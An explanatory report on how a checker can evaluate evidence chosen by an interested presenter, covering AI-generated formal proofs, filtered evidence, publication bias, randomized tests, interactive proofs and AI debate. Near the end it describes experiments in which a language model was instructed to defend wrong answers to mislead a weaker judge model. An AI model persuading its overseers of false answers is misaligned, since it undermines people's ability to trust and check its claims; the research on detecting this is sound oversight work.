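Later cases show that the difficulty of reading a statement has little to do with the length of its proof. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said that he did not fully understand it. The hypothesis itself takes only a few lines to state once someone has defined the function it concerns. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports Mathlib certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on 25 November that nobody outside the team had confirmed the statement, but the same newspaper had already quoted the certificate.)

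Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, was harder. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved existence. It kept the 1,147-page written proof private while five outside physicists examined the result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied after checking that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to understand the written proof fully.

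Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, disagreed in his blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He quoted a passage from the official problem under which a weak kind of existence doesn't count unless the solver also proves further properties, and argued that OpenAI had proved only the weak kind. If he is right, OpenAI's claim to have solved part of the prize problem is false even though every line of the code is valid. Edward Witten, who helped write the problem, called the proof "a very important milestone", but it could be one without meeting the conditions of the prize. The kernel can't settle this disagreement, because someone has to compare the English text with the Lean text and decide whether "existence" means the same thing in both.

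### The 722 manuscripts

Outside experts read the Riemann and Yang–Mills statements because those problems are famous. Most AI-generated results will get much less attention. On 6 October, the day Bastounis and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering the 372 groups of results mentioned earlier. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, a single AI agent had produced nearly all of them from one prompt, using on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said it would add more.

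Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42 per cent of the 372 results, which is about 156 and leaves about 216 without one. For each of the 156, a reader can be confident that some formal theorem is true, but still has to check that it is the theorem announced in the manuscript, and cannot assume that the manuscript's own argument works. For the other 216, the reader has only the manuscript and must rely on someone having read it well.

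## How much force does a one-sided argument lose?

Lean can confirm a theorem about prime numbers, but it can't confirm that a drug works or that a suspect is guilty. For claims like these, the checker has only defeasible arguments. If the checker knows the presenter's reporting rule, the earlier formula corrects for the presenter's choice of evidence. Usually the checker has to guess the rule, and the size of the correction depends heavily on the guess.

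### The clever arguer

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B has hired a clever arguer, who may say only true things but need not say everything he knows. The arguer points out that box B has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. He lists other signs that favour box B and omits any that favour box A. Each statement is evidence, but if the checker simply adds them up, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the checker believe anything.

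Yudkowsky answers that the checker must update on the fact that this arguer chose to say this, as well as on what he said. In his simpler example, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads.

In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Zack Davis (2019) calculated the odds that the coin favours heads, given this report. If the reporter would have named those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds, making them 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. But if the reporter names every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 2³/2⁷, or 1 to 16, a probability of 6 per cent.

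A clever arguer usually makes his points one at a time, and the checker doesn't know how many are coming. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky described how the probability should move. It rises as long as the arguer keeps making points, because each one rules out the possibility that he had fewer. It drops sharply when he stops, because he evidently has no more. To put numbers on this, suppose the arguer mentions every head in the ten flips, one by one, without saying which flip it was:

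| Heads mentioned so far | Probability that the coin favours heads, while he is still talking | The same, once he has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 59% | 6% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 7 | 97% | 94% |

An arguer who stops after three heads has therefore harmed his own case. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the strength of arguments follows a bell curve. In that model, a weak argument for a belief can be a reason to move away from it when someone has censored the evidence. Few real arguments allow such calculations, but another comment under Yudkowsky's essay suggests a rough test. The checker can estimate how good a case a capable arguer could have made from evenly balanced evidence, then raise the probability if the actual case is better and lower it if it is worse. In the table, evenly balanced evidence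 would give the arguer five heads to report.

Yudkowsky warned against using this correction as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument because someone selected it. People who have followed a dispute for years usually know the best arguments for their own side, so an opponent's silence about those arguments gives them no reason to suspect there are more. The blue stamp then counts in full, because the discount applies to evidence that the checker has not already seen.

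A checker who is wrong about the rule can end up far from the truth. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 flips it will produce about 100 tails, and a reporter can choose to mention only those. Suppose a listener wrongly thinks the reporter is impartial, and is trying to decide whether the coin is this one or one that lands tails 99 per cent of the time. Ten reported tails would multiply the listener's odds by 99¹⁰, or nearly 10²⁰, in favour of the wrong coin.

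Comparing several reporters helps if only one is selective, but not if they all lean the same way. Davis describes a community that punishes members who report more than one fact favouring the rival party for every three favouring their own. The members may all be sincere and still give outsiders a distorted picture. As a partial remedy, he proposes that people say openly how they select the facts they report.

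But nobody could make the correction in full. Ten flips have 1,024 possible results, and for each result a truthful reporter can reveal any of 1,024 sets of flips. That allows 1,024 to the power of 1,024 different rules for what to reveal, a number with more than 3,000 digits, not counting rules that involve chance. In a 2020 essay on how hard the problem is, included in LessWrong's list *Filtered Evidence*, Abram Demski accepted that perfect updating is impossible because, in the worst case, knowing why a speaker said something requires knowing everything the speaker will say later. In the table, for example, the third head leaves the checker at 59 per cent or 6 per cent, depending on whether the arguer goes on. A checker has to settle for trying a few plausible rules and seeing how much the answer varies.

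### Counting the attempts

For scientific studies, the most important part of the rule is often how many studies the presenter ran. Suppose a study detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the trials in the earlier examples. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16, which raises a checker's probability that the effect is real from 50 to 94 per cent.

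A presenter who runs 20 independent studies is practically certain to get at least one success if the effect is real. If there is no effect, the probability of at least one success is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. When the presenter shows just one success, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, and the checker's confidence that the effect is real ends at 61 per cent.

Three successes would be overwhelming evidence if only three studies had been run, with a ratio of 16³ = 4,096. But if the checker knows only that at least three of 20 studies succeeded, the ratio is about 13, because that would happen about 7.5 per cent of the time even with no effect.

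| Studies run | Ratio if the presenter shows one success | Ratio if the presenter shows three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 7.0 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 87 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.1 |

As the number of studies grows, both ratios approach 1 and the successes lose their value as evidence. The same happens when a presenter can keep running studies until one succeeds.

The right-hand column assumes that the presenter shows three successes and stops, even if there were more. If the checker learned that exactly three of the 20 studies had succeeded, that would be strong evidence against the effect, with a ratio of about 1 to 78 million, because a real effect would have produced about 16 successes. Admitting even one or two failures weakens the presenter's case considerably. Reporting that the first study failed and the second succeeded, instead of reporting only the success, lowers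 the ratio from 16 to 3.4. With two failures and a success, the ratio is 0.7, which counts slightly against the effect.

When the checker doesn't know how many studies there were, the right figure is far below the midpoint between the extremes. Suppose the presenter is equally likely to have run one study or 100, and shows one success. The probability of this is about 0.90 with a real effect and 0.52 without one, a ratio of only 1.7. The ratio is this low because, when there is no effect, nearly all the successes that reach the checker come from presenters who ran 100 studies.

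### What journals leave out

This kind of selection can happen without anyone planning it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, distinguishes between publishers' preference for papers that find an effect and researchers' focus on the results that make their variable look important. Journal readers see only the results that remain after both kinds of selection.

Measuring the omission requires a record of the studies that were not published. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues found one for antidepressants in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, where companies must register the trials they intend to use in seeking approval. Journals had published nearly all the trials that the agency judged favourable. Most of the others were either unpublished or written up in a way that made them look favourable. The omissions were like those in the drug example at the beginning of the report, but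 they occurred across a whole literature rather than in one person's presentation.

Selection by publishers also makes real effects look larger. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, cites work showing that published estimates in policy analysis are often too high by a factor of two or even much more. Honest studies can produce errors of this size, especially when they are small and the effects they measure are small. Suppose the true effect equals one standard error (the typical size of a study's random error), and journals publish only estimates of at least 1.96 standard errors in its favour. The published estimates will average about 2.5 times the true effect. If the true effect is instead 2.8 standard errors, which such a study detects 80 per cent of the time, the published estimates will average only about an eighth too high.

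### Choosing the method

A presenter can show the checker all the data and still select which analysis to report. The same trial might offer five measures of recovery, two groups to compare the patients with, and two ways of handling people who dropped out, which makes 20 possible analyses. If these were independent, a drug with no effect would look successful in at least one of them 64 per cent of the time, as with 20 separate studies. Because the analyses share the same patients, they tend to agree, so the figure will be lower. How much lower depends on how strongly they agree.

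GiveWell quotes the researcher David Roodman on the temptation, after months of assembling a data set, to "zero in" on the preliminary results that show one's variable to be important. This kind of selection is harder for a checker to limit than selection among trials, because a trial costs money and leaves traces, such as patients and hospital records, while another analysis takes a few minutes and the researcher may not even remember it. The next section covers the remedy of fixing the analysis in advance.

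A presenter can also select which experts to quote. Suppose that an expert endorses a true claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.3, independently of other experts. One expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If the presenter consulted ten experts and quotes one who agreed, the ratio is 1.03.

### Choosing the explanation

In the cases so far, disclosing everything would have solved the problem. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies presenters who cannot hide or change any data and persuade only by proposing a way to interpret it. In the main example, an entrepreneur has founded five companies, of which the first two failed and the last three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and starts out thinking every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally plausible.

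If the same success rate applies to all five companies, the sixth has a 4/7 chance of succeeding, or 57 per cent. The presenter says the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three results count. That would make the chance 4/5, or 80 per cent.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people accept whichever story makes the data more probable. The constant rate gives this exact sequence a probability of 1/60. Under the presenter's story, the two failures have a probability of 1/3 and the three successes 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. The presenter's story makes the data five times more probable, so people accept it even if the constant rate is true.

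The investor has forgotten that the presenter picked the turning point after seeing the results. A single change could have come at any of four points. An investor who initially gives "no change" a probability of 1/2, and splits the rest equally among the four points, should arrive at about 70 per cent by averaging over all five stories. One who starts out 90 per cent sure that nothing changed should arrive at 61 per cent. Averaging therefore removes some of the bias, but the presenter still gains by getting the investor to take the possibility of a change seriously. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also report that their main results hold when people average over stories or are more sceptical of presenters with a stake in the outcome.

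More data may not help. A longer record gives the presenter more places to put the turning point, and when outcomes are very random, the true story fits them poorly, so the presenter can easily find one that fits better. The presenter is still limited, because a story that fits well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data should not change anyone's mind much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example is a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody could use this to convince us that the player is the next LeBron James, because players that good are very rare and successful free throws are common.

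*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues that choosing which private facts to disclose and choosing a story for public facts are mathematically the same problem. They still differ in practice, because a checker may be unable to find withheld facts, but anyone with the data can think of rival stories. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's investor is easy to mislead mainly because, in their model, the investor cannot invent rival stories.

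Presenters can also supply stories before the data arrive. In Aina's *Tailored Stories*, a presenter offers several interpretations without controlling or knowing what the listener will observe. A fund manager might tell clients that a good year would show skill and a bad one would show that the market was irrational, so that they have an explanation flattering to the manager in either case.

Listeners can guard against one-sided arguments by demanding more than a good fit with the data. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) compares two kinds of listener who hear that one thing causes another. Even naive listeners reject a claim that conflicts with the data. Sophisticated listeners worry that the supposed effect may be the cause, and accept the claim only if the data rule out every alternative. An argument that passes this stricter test is close to a proof, but many true causal claims would fail it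 because the available data fit more than one explanation.

### When selected evidence remains strong

A selected success loses force because a presenter could also have found one for a false claim. If this is very unlikely, selection does little damage. Suppose a test gives a false positive once in a million tries and detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time. A success selected from 20 attempts has a likelihood ratio of about 50,000, which is lower than the 800,000 for a single attempt but still very large.

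The checker doesn't need to know exactly how many attempts the presenter made in such a case. The chance of a false positive in N attempts is at most N times the chance in one. If the presenter could not have made more than 1,000 attempts, the chance here is at most 1 in 1,000, and the ratio is at least 800. A factor such as 641 is the extreme case, where the false positive rate is zero.

Selected evidence can even be more informative than random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares random observations with an equal number that a presenter picked as the highest from a larger set. One application is an exam in which candidates choose which questions to answer.

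Suppose a candidate's score on each question is their ability plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 point. An examiner who picks one question at random gets an estimate with a typical error of 1 point. If the candidate submits the best of ten answers, the score is on average 1.54 points above their ability, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. An examiner who knows it is the best of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than one random question gives.

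This works because very large errors are rare in a normal distribution, so the best scores of equally able candidates lie close together. Exponential errors are mostly small but occasionally very large in the candidate's favour, so the best score often reflects one freak result. The best of ten then has a standard deviation of 1.24, against 1 for a random answer. Di Tillio and colleagues show that picking the highest observation helps the checker if the errors have a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel distribution, and does harm if the tail is thicker. With Gumbel errors, selection makes no difference. For several observations at once, their result needs a stronger condition on the distribution.

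The result depends on some conditions that an interested presenter will often violate:

- The checker must know that the presenter selected, and from how many observations. An examiner who takes the best of ten for a random answer overrates the candidate by 1.54 points. One who corrects for ten when there were really 100 still overrates the candidate by almost a point.
- The presenter must pick the highest observations. If the checker sees only results above some fixed threshold, selection does harm even with normal errors. A journal that publishes only results above a threshold selects in this second way.
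- The checker must learn how high the observation is, and not just that it passed. In the example with 20 studies, all successes looked alike, so a success out of 20 could not stand out from a success out of one.

The 2018 version of the paper, also by Di Tillio and colleagues, makes the first condition explicit: it states the main result for anticipated selection and treats uncertain and unanticipated selection separately. The result also compares the selected evidence only with an equally small random sample. An examiner who saw all ten answers could average them, with a typical error of 0.32 points, so full disclosure is still better for a checker who has time to read everything.

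### Do people make the correction?

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of six legal cases. Some students acted as jurors, reading both sides' arguments and voting. Others read only one side's arguments, or none, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. In the instructions for every case, the researchers reminded these students that the jurors had more information.

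Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Jurors predicted 11.3. These students were also slightly more confident than the jurors. When asked for a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number, they gave ranges 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for the jurors. Yet the students who had read the plaintiff's side were less accurate than the jurors, and those with the defendant's side were no more accurate.

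A shift of one or two votes in 20 is modest, and the bias was smaller in cases where one side was clearly stronger. But the task should have been easy, because the arguments used only facts from the background summary, which everyone had, and Brenner and colleagues made them easy to predict. Easwaran defended philosophical arguments on the grounds that readers can find the opposing argument by thinking. These readers could have done that, but on the whole they didn't do it enough. The bias became much smaller when the experimenters required people to judge the relative strength of the other side.

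The jurors' votes depended on taste as well as evidence, so there was no single correct answer to compare the predictions with. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed a task that has one. Participants estimate the average of six numbers that a computer draws at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant sees one of the six and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows the remaining numbers on the guessed side of 100, adding others at random if there are fewer than three. After a guess of "above", every number still hidden must be 50, 70 or 90, so the participant should count each as 70.

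In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two numbers stayed hidden. The visible numbers average 130, but counting each hidden number as 70 gives the right estimate, (520 + 2 × 70)/6 = 110. The median estimate was 110 in a control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and 120 among the 74 who had to work out the hidden values themselves.

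Participants differed more than these middling estimates suggest. Enke sorted them by the method that best explained their answers and found that 60 per cent either made the full correction or ignored the hidden numbers entirely. Before starting, all participants had passed a test on how the computer chose which numbers to report, so ignorance of that rule can't explain the neglect. Telling them the correct average after each round did not reduce it.

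Enke's further experiments suggest that many people did not think of the hidden numbers at all. Making the arithmetic harder increased the neglect, even when it was just as easy to work out what a hidden number must be. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. Barron, Huck and Jehiel, in *Everyday econometricians*, also found strong evidence of such neglect in people learning from others, and it was worse when the others were more sophisticated.

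Enke's reminder and the question about the other side in Brenner and colleagues' study both take little effort, and a checker can use them without the presenter's help. They prompt the checker to think about what is missing but don't reveal what it is. Enke's participants could work out that a hidden number averaged 70 because they knew the computer's rule, whereas a doctor who remembers that there may be unpublished trials still doesn't know how many there are.

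Language models increasingly act as checkers too. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) had some models try to persuade others and examined the reasoning of the receiving models. Most of them used the information to update their beliefs, but the paper acknowledges that it is difficult to measure whether such updates are rational. Enke's task would make this easier because it has a known correct answer. A model that used all the information on the screen but considered nothing else would answer 130.

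## How can a checker limit the presenter's choice of evidence?

Restricting a presenter's choice of evidence beforehand is often easier than correcting for it afterwards. Tests for prime numbers show how much this restriction can achieve, because we can calculate how much a presenter gains by choosing the evidence.

### A test that relies on chance

The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number n is prime by running a short calculation on smaller numbers. Every smaller number passes if n is prime, but at most a quarter pass if n is an odd composite number. Mathematicians call a number that fails a "witness" because a single failure proves that n is composite.

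To test whether n = 4,294,967,297, which is 2³² + 1, is prime, we pick any number between 1 and n, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat. If n were prime, 32 squarings would always lead to 1, and the remainder just before the first 1 would be n − 1. Starting from 3, we never reach n − 1, so n is composite. Starting from 2, we get 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then 4,294,967,296, which is n − 1, so 2 passes the test even though n is composite.

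If the checker picks ten numbers at random, the probability that a composite number passes all ten trials is at most 1/4¹⁰, which is less than one in a million. The probability that a number n that passed is composite also depends on how likely n was to be prime before the test. About one in 115 odd numbers with 100 digits is prime. If we pick such a number at random and it passes ten trials, the probability that it is composite is at most 114/4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,000. If it passes ten more, that probability falls below one in nine billion.

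Suppose a presenter wants us to believe that the composite number 4,294,967,297 is prime, and shows us ten trials, using the numbers 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. All ten pass. Only 5,462 of the numbers below 4,294,967,297 pass, so a number drawn at random would pass about once in 786,000 draws, but a presenter who can choose the numbers has thousands of passing ones to pick from.

Easwaran concluded that a proof of this kind is not transferable. The author knows they picked the numbers at random, but a reader who sees only the numbers and the calculations has to trust that the author did so.

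Agreeing on a standard list of numbers, such as successive groups of digits of π, is a safe way to limit the presenter's choice only when the presenter cannot choose n. Easwaran points out that the presenter may otherwise be able to choose n to suit the list. For example, 3,215,031,751 passes with 2, 3, 5 and 7, although it is 151 × 751 × 28,351. It is the only composite number below 25 billion that passes with all four, but a presenter may need only one such number.

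### Should mathematicians accept such proofs?

Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looked for a good reason why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs and found none that satisfied him. Mathematicians accept trial division, which tests whether n is prime by dividing it by every number up to its square root. Trial division doesn't explain why a number is prime, so a wish for understanding can't be the reason. Fallis argued that reliability can't be the reason either, because trial division takes far more calculations than a probabilistic proof, and any of them could go wrong.

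His conclusion about reliability holds, but the total number of calculations matters less than he suggests. A slip in trial division makes a composite number look prime only if it happens at one of the few divisions that would have revealed a factor. If the chance of a slip at that division is one in a billion, 15 random trials are still less likely to pass a composite number.

Easwaran considered the suggestion that readers could rerun the test, but objected that they would use different numbers and so produce a new argument instead of receiving the author's. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, answered that readers of ordinary proofs do the same. An author may write that 3/10 is less than 4/13 without showing the working, and one reader will check it by cross-multiplying while another compares decimals. In Jackson's view, the author passes on a claim and a method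 for confirming it. The list of numbers the author used is only a historical detail, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma in a different way.

For a checker who faces an interested presenter, this dispute is mostly about the word "transferable". The presenter's list provides almost no evidence, while the checker's own draws are nearly conclusive. Unlike a deductive proof, however, those draws convince only the checker. Anyone can confirm the factor 641 by doing the division, but to rely on the draws, other people must trust the checker or make new draws themselves.

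The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in her blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012), connects transferability with the history of proof, arguing that deductive proofs grew out of debates in ancient Greece in which one speaker tried to establish a conclusion and an opponent tried to block it. Once people wrote proofs down, the rule that no step may have a counterexample replaced the opponent. An opponent has no reason to trust the speaker, so the speaker can't rely on numbers they may have cherry-picked, though in a live debate the opponent could choose the numbers.

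### Drawing after the claim

The checker must also wait until the presenter has stated the claim. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that shows why. It checks whether someone has multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers) correctly.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). A presenter claims that their product is C, with the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). The last entry should be 8. The checker tosses a coin for each column to get a vector t made of 0s and 1s. It then works out Bt, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with Ct:

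- With t = (1, 1), A(Bt) is (8, 18) and Ct is (8, 19), so the checker rejects the claim.
- With t = (1, 0), both are (4, 10), and the wrong product passes because the 0 hides the column with the error.

Suppose that C has a wrong entry in some column. Once coin flips have set the other entries of t, changing the entry for this column from 0 to 1 changes A(Bt) − Ct. At most one of the two values can therefore make A(Bt) equal Ct, so a wrong product of any size passes one round with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes twenty rounds is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to multiply the matrices in the usual way.

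If the presenter picks the vector, they can choose all zeros, and any claimed product will pass. The test also gives no protection if the checker picks the vector but the presenter learns it before stating C, because the presenter can then put the errors where the vector has zeros.

Freivalds's test needs only the claim from the presenter. In an interactive proof, the checker also asks questions that the presenter has to answer. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. They required completeness, meaning that an honest presenter can almost always convince the checker of a true claim, and soundness, meaning that no presenter, however powerful, has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

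Suppose a presenter claims that two wines taste different, but the checker can't tell them apart. The checker tosses a coin out of the presenter's sight to decide which wine to pour, then asks the presenter which one it is. If the wines are identical, the presenter can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. If the presenter had chosen the order, 20 correct answers would not be evidence that the wines differ. The checker can become convinced of a difference it can't taste, provided that the glasses, the temperature and its own expression don't reveal which wine it poured.

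The method in the wine example also works for many other kinds of claim. Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that a checker with little time can, with the help of a powerful enough presenter, verify any claim that a computer could settle using a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need billions of years.

### Questioning a language model

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when a person could use this approach to check the claims of a language model. Their main condition is that each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. They also allow for mistakes by the person. If a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most q, and the person executes the check correctly with probability at least c, then the false claim passes with probability at most

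1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer multiplies these figures over successive rounds and accepts the claim once the product falls below a chosen risk. For Freivalds's test, q is 1/2. If the reviewer carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly, the figure for each round is 0.55, and six rounds bring the risk of accepting a wrong product below 5 per cent. But the reviewer rejects the claim after a single failed check, and the chance of making no mistake in six rounds is only 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, so the reviewer might reject nearly half of all correct products.

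Zhang and colleagues also consider a model's claim that a ten-session conference timetable has no conflicts. The timetable has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If it breaks only one, a randomly chosen requirement will be the broken one 1 per cent of the time. Reducing the risk of missing the fault to 5 per cent would take 332 rounds with the same reviewer, more than three times as many checks as going through the whole list once. Random checks save work only if a false claim would fail many of them, as a composite number does in the Miller–Rabin test.

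The same example shows why free conversation is hard to turn into a proof. The reviewer may want to follow up on suspicious answers, but nobody knows how likely a question such as "Why did you put the panel there?" is to expose a conflict. If only one round in five uses a random requirement, the reviewer needs 1,663 rounds. The theorems are sound, but anyone applying them has to supply the probabilities, and nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such checks. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five rounds of Freivalds's test meet both error targets and multiplying the matrices directly does not. However, the example relies on assumed figures for how tiring each task is, and the advantage disappears if direct multiplication is half as tiring as they assume.

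They also ran simulations in which one model questioned another, without prescribed checks or known probabilities. In one, they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of them. Haiku accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, though the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are low, but these results cover only two sets of instructions, and soundness requires a limit on the rate for every strategy a presenter might use.

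Zhang and colleagues report that Haiku accepted unchanged 7 of the 47 wrong answers that Sonnet gave without such instructions. The earlier figures from Sedoc and colleagues imply that it accepted about half, although both papers draw on the same project. Haiku's real error rate on these questions is therefore uncertain.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A checker usually can't pick experiments at random, because the scientist has no list of possible experiments, but the scientist can give up some choices before seeing any results. In preregistration, researchers publish what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they collect the data. A trial registry lists the trials that researchers have started, including those that are never published in a journal. If all ten trials of the drug in our example were in a registry, the presenter could not hide the seven unfavourable ones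 from a checker who looked there.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large trials of heart disease treatments funded by an American government institute. More than half of the trials from before 2000, when registration became the rule, reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but fewer than one in ten of the later trials did. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) studied registered reports in psychology, for which a journal accepts a study's plan before anyone knows the results. Fewer than half of these papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with nearly all ordinary papers.

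Selection may not explain all of these large gaps. Standard treatments for heart disease had improved by 2000, so a new one had to work better to show a benefit, and psychologists may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. But such differences probably don't fully explain the gaps either, since a success rate of nearly 100 per cent would require researchers to be almost always right and their studies to almost never miss a real effect.

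Registration helps only if someone compares the published paper with the plan, because researchers may quietly switch to a different outcome. They may also look at the data before they register, or run informal pilot studies and register only the ideas that worked. The presenter still chooses the plan, so a company can preregister a trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's drug, then report the results exactly as planned.

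### Committing to the data

A presenter who already has the data can commit to all of it before the checker decides what to inspect. One way is to publish a hash, a short string calculated from the data file. With a good method, nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash, so the presenter can't change the file later without the checker noticing.

Suppose a hospital claims that its database of 100,000 operations records complications correctly. The hospital publishes a hash of the database, and the checker then draws 300 operations at random and compares each record with the patient's file. If 1 per cent of the records are wrong, the probability that the checker misses all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The hospital has to publish the hash before the draw because, if it knew which 300 operations the checker would draw, it could correct only those records.

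An audit of this size usually detects common errors but often misses rare ones. If the hospital falsified only ten records, perhaps those of patients who died, 300 draws would miss them all about 97 per cent of the time. To reduce the chance of missing them all to 5 per cent, the checker would have to inspect about a quarter of the database.

The audit also can't reveal operations that the hospital left out before it published the hash, because the checker draws only from the published database. To find those, the checker should draw from a list that the hospital didn't compile for the audit, such as insurance payments, and see whether each operation appears in the database. The insurance list may have gaps too, but the hospital has less control over it.

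### Proving that an answer is complete

A commitment can also let a presenter prove that a database contains nothing else of a certain kind. In the earlier example, a traveller wanted to know whether there was a flight at nine o'clock. Suppose the airline has sorted its flights by time and published a hash of the list. It can prove that no flight leaves between 8.45 and 9.30 by showing the traveller the 8.40 and 9.35 flights, with evidence that they are next to each other in the list.

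That evidence can be short. The airline hashes each flight, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until one hash is left, which it publishes. To show that a flight is at a certain place in a list of a million, it needs to supply only 20 of the intermediate hashes. The traveller can recalculate the published hash from these and the flight itself. The internet's domain name system similarly uses neighbouring entries to prove that a name doesn't exist.

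A trial registry sorted by drug could do the same. A presenter asked for all the trials of a drug would have to show an unbroken run of entries, with a different drug at either end, and couldn't drop seven from the middle. The inference from silence, which was defeasible when we knew only the airline's habits, now follows almost deductively from the published hash, provided the list is in order. An airline that put a nine o'clock flight at the end of its list could still hide it by showing the traveller the same two neighbouring entries, so someone has to check the order or compile the list independently. The proof also covers only the trials in the registry.

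### Evidence that nobody collected

None of these methods can reveal evidence that doesn't exist. If every trial of a drug lasted three months, complete and honest records contain nothing about its effects after five years. A presenter who suspects a problem may prefer not to look for it. A duty to publish every trial can strengthen this motive, because the only way left to avoid publishing an unfavourable result is not to run the trial. In such cases, the checker needs some control over what people measure. A regulator, for example, can refuse to approve a drug without a longer trial.

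### An opposing advocate

A checker who doesn't know what to ask for can rely on an opponent who wants the presenter to lose. In the earlier coin example, the arguer mentions every head and no tails. If an opponent mentions every tail, the checker learns all ten results and doesn't have to correct for what either side chose to mention. But the opponent must know the facts the presenter left out and be able to prove them. An opponent who has never heard of the seven unfavourable trials can only ask whether any unfavourable trials exist.

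In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their human overseers. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

In experiments from 2024, the benefit of debate depended on what the judge could see. Debate helped in experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak gains or none when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed more often with a stronger single adviser, which made them less accurate. The experimenters had told the adviser to defend the wrong answer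 half the time, so these comparisons make single advisers look worse than they would in ordinary use.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already had strong views about COVID-19. After a debate, people judged 70.1 per cent of the claims correctly. Language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5 per cent correctly.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Neither the first model nor the critic had to defend an answer it would reject. The judges' score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five combinations of models,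 mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference for the other two.

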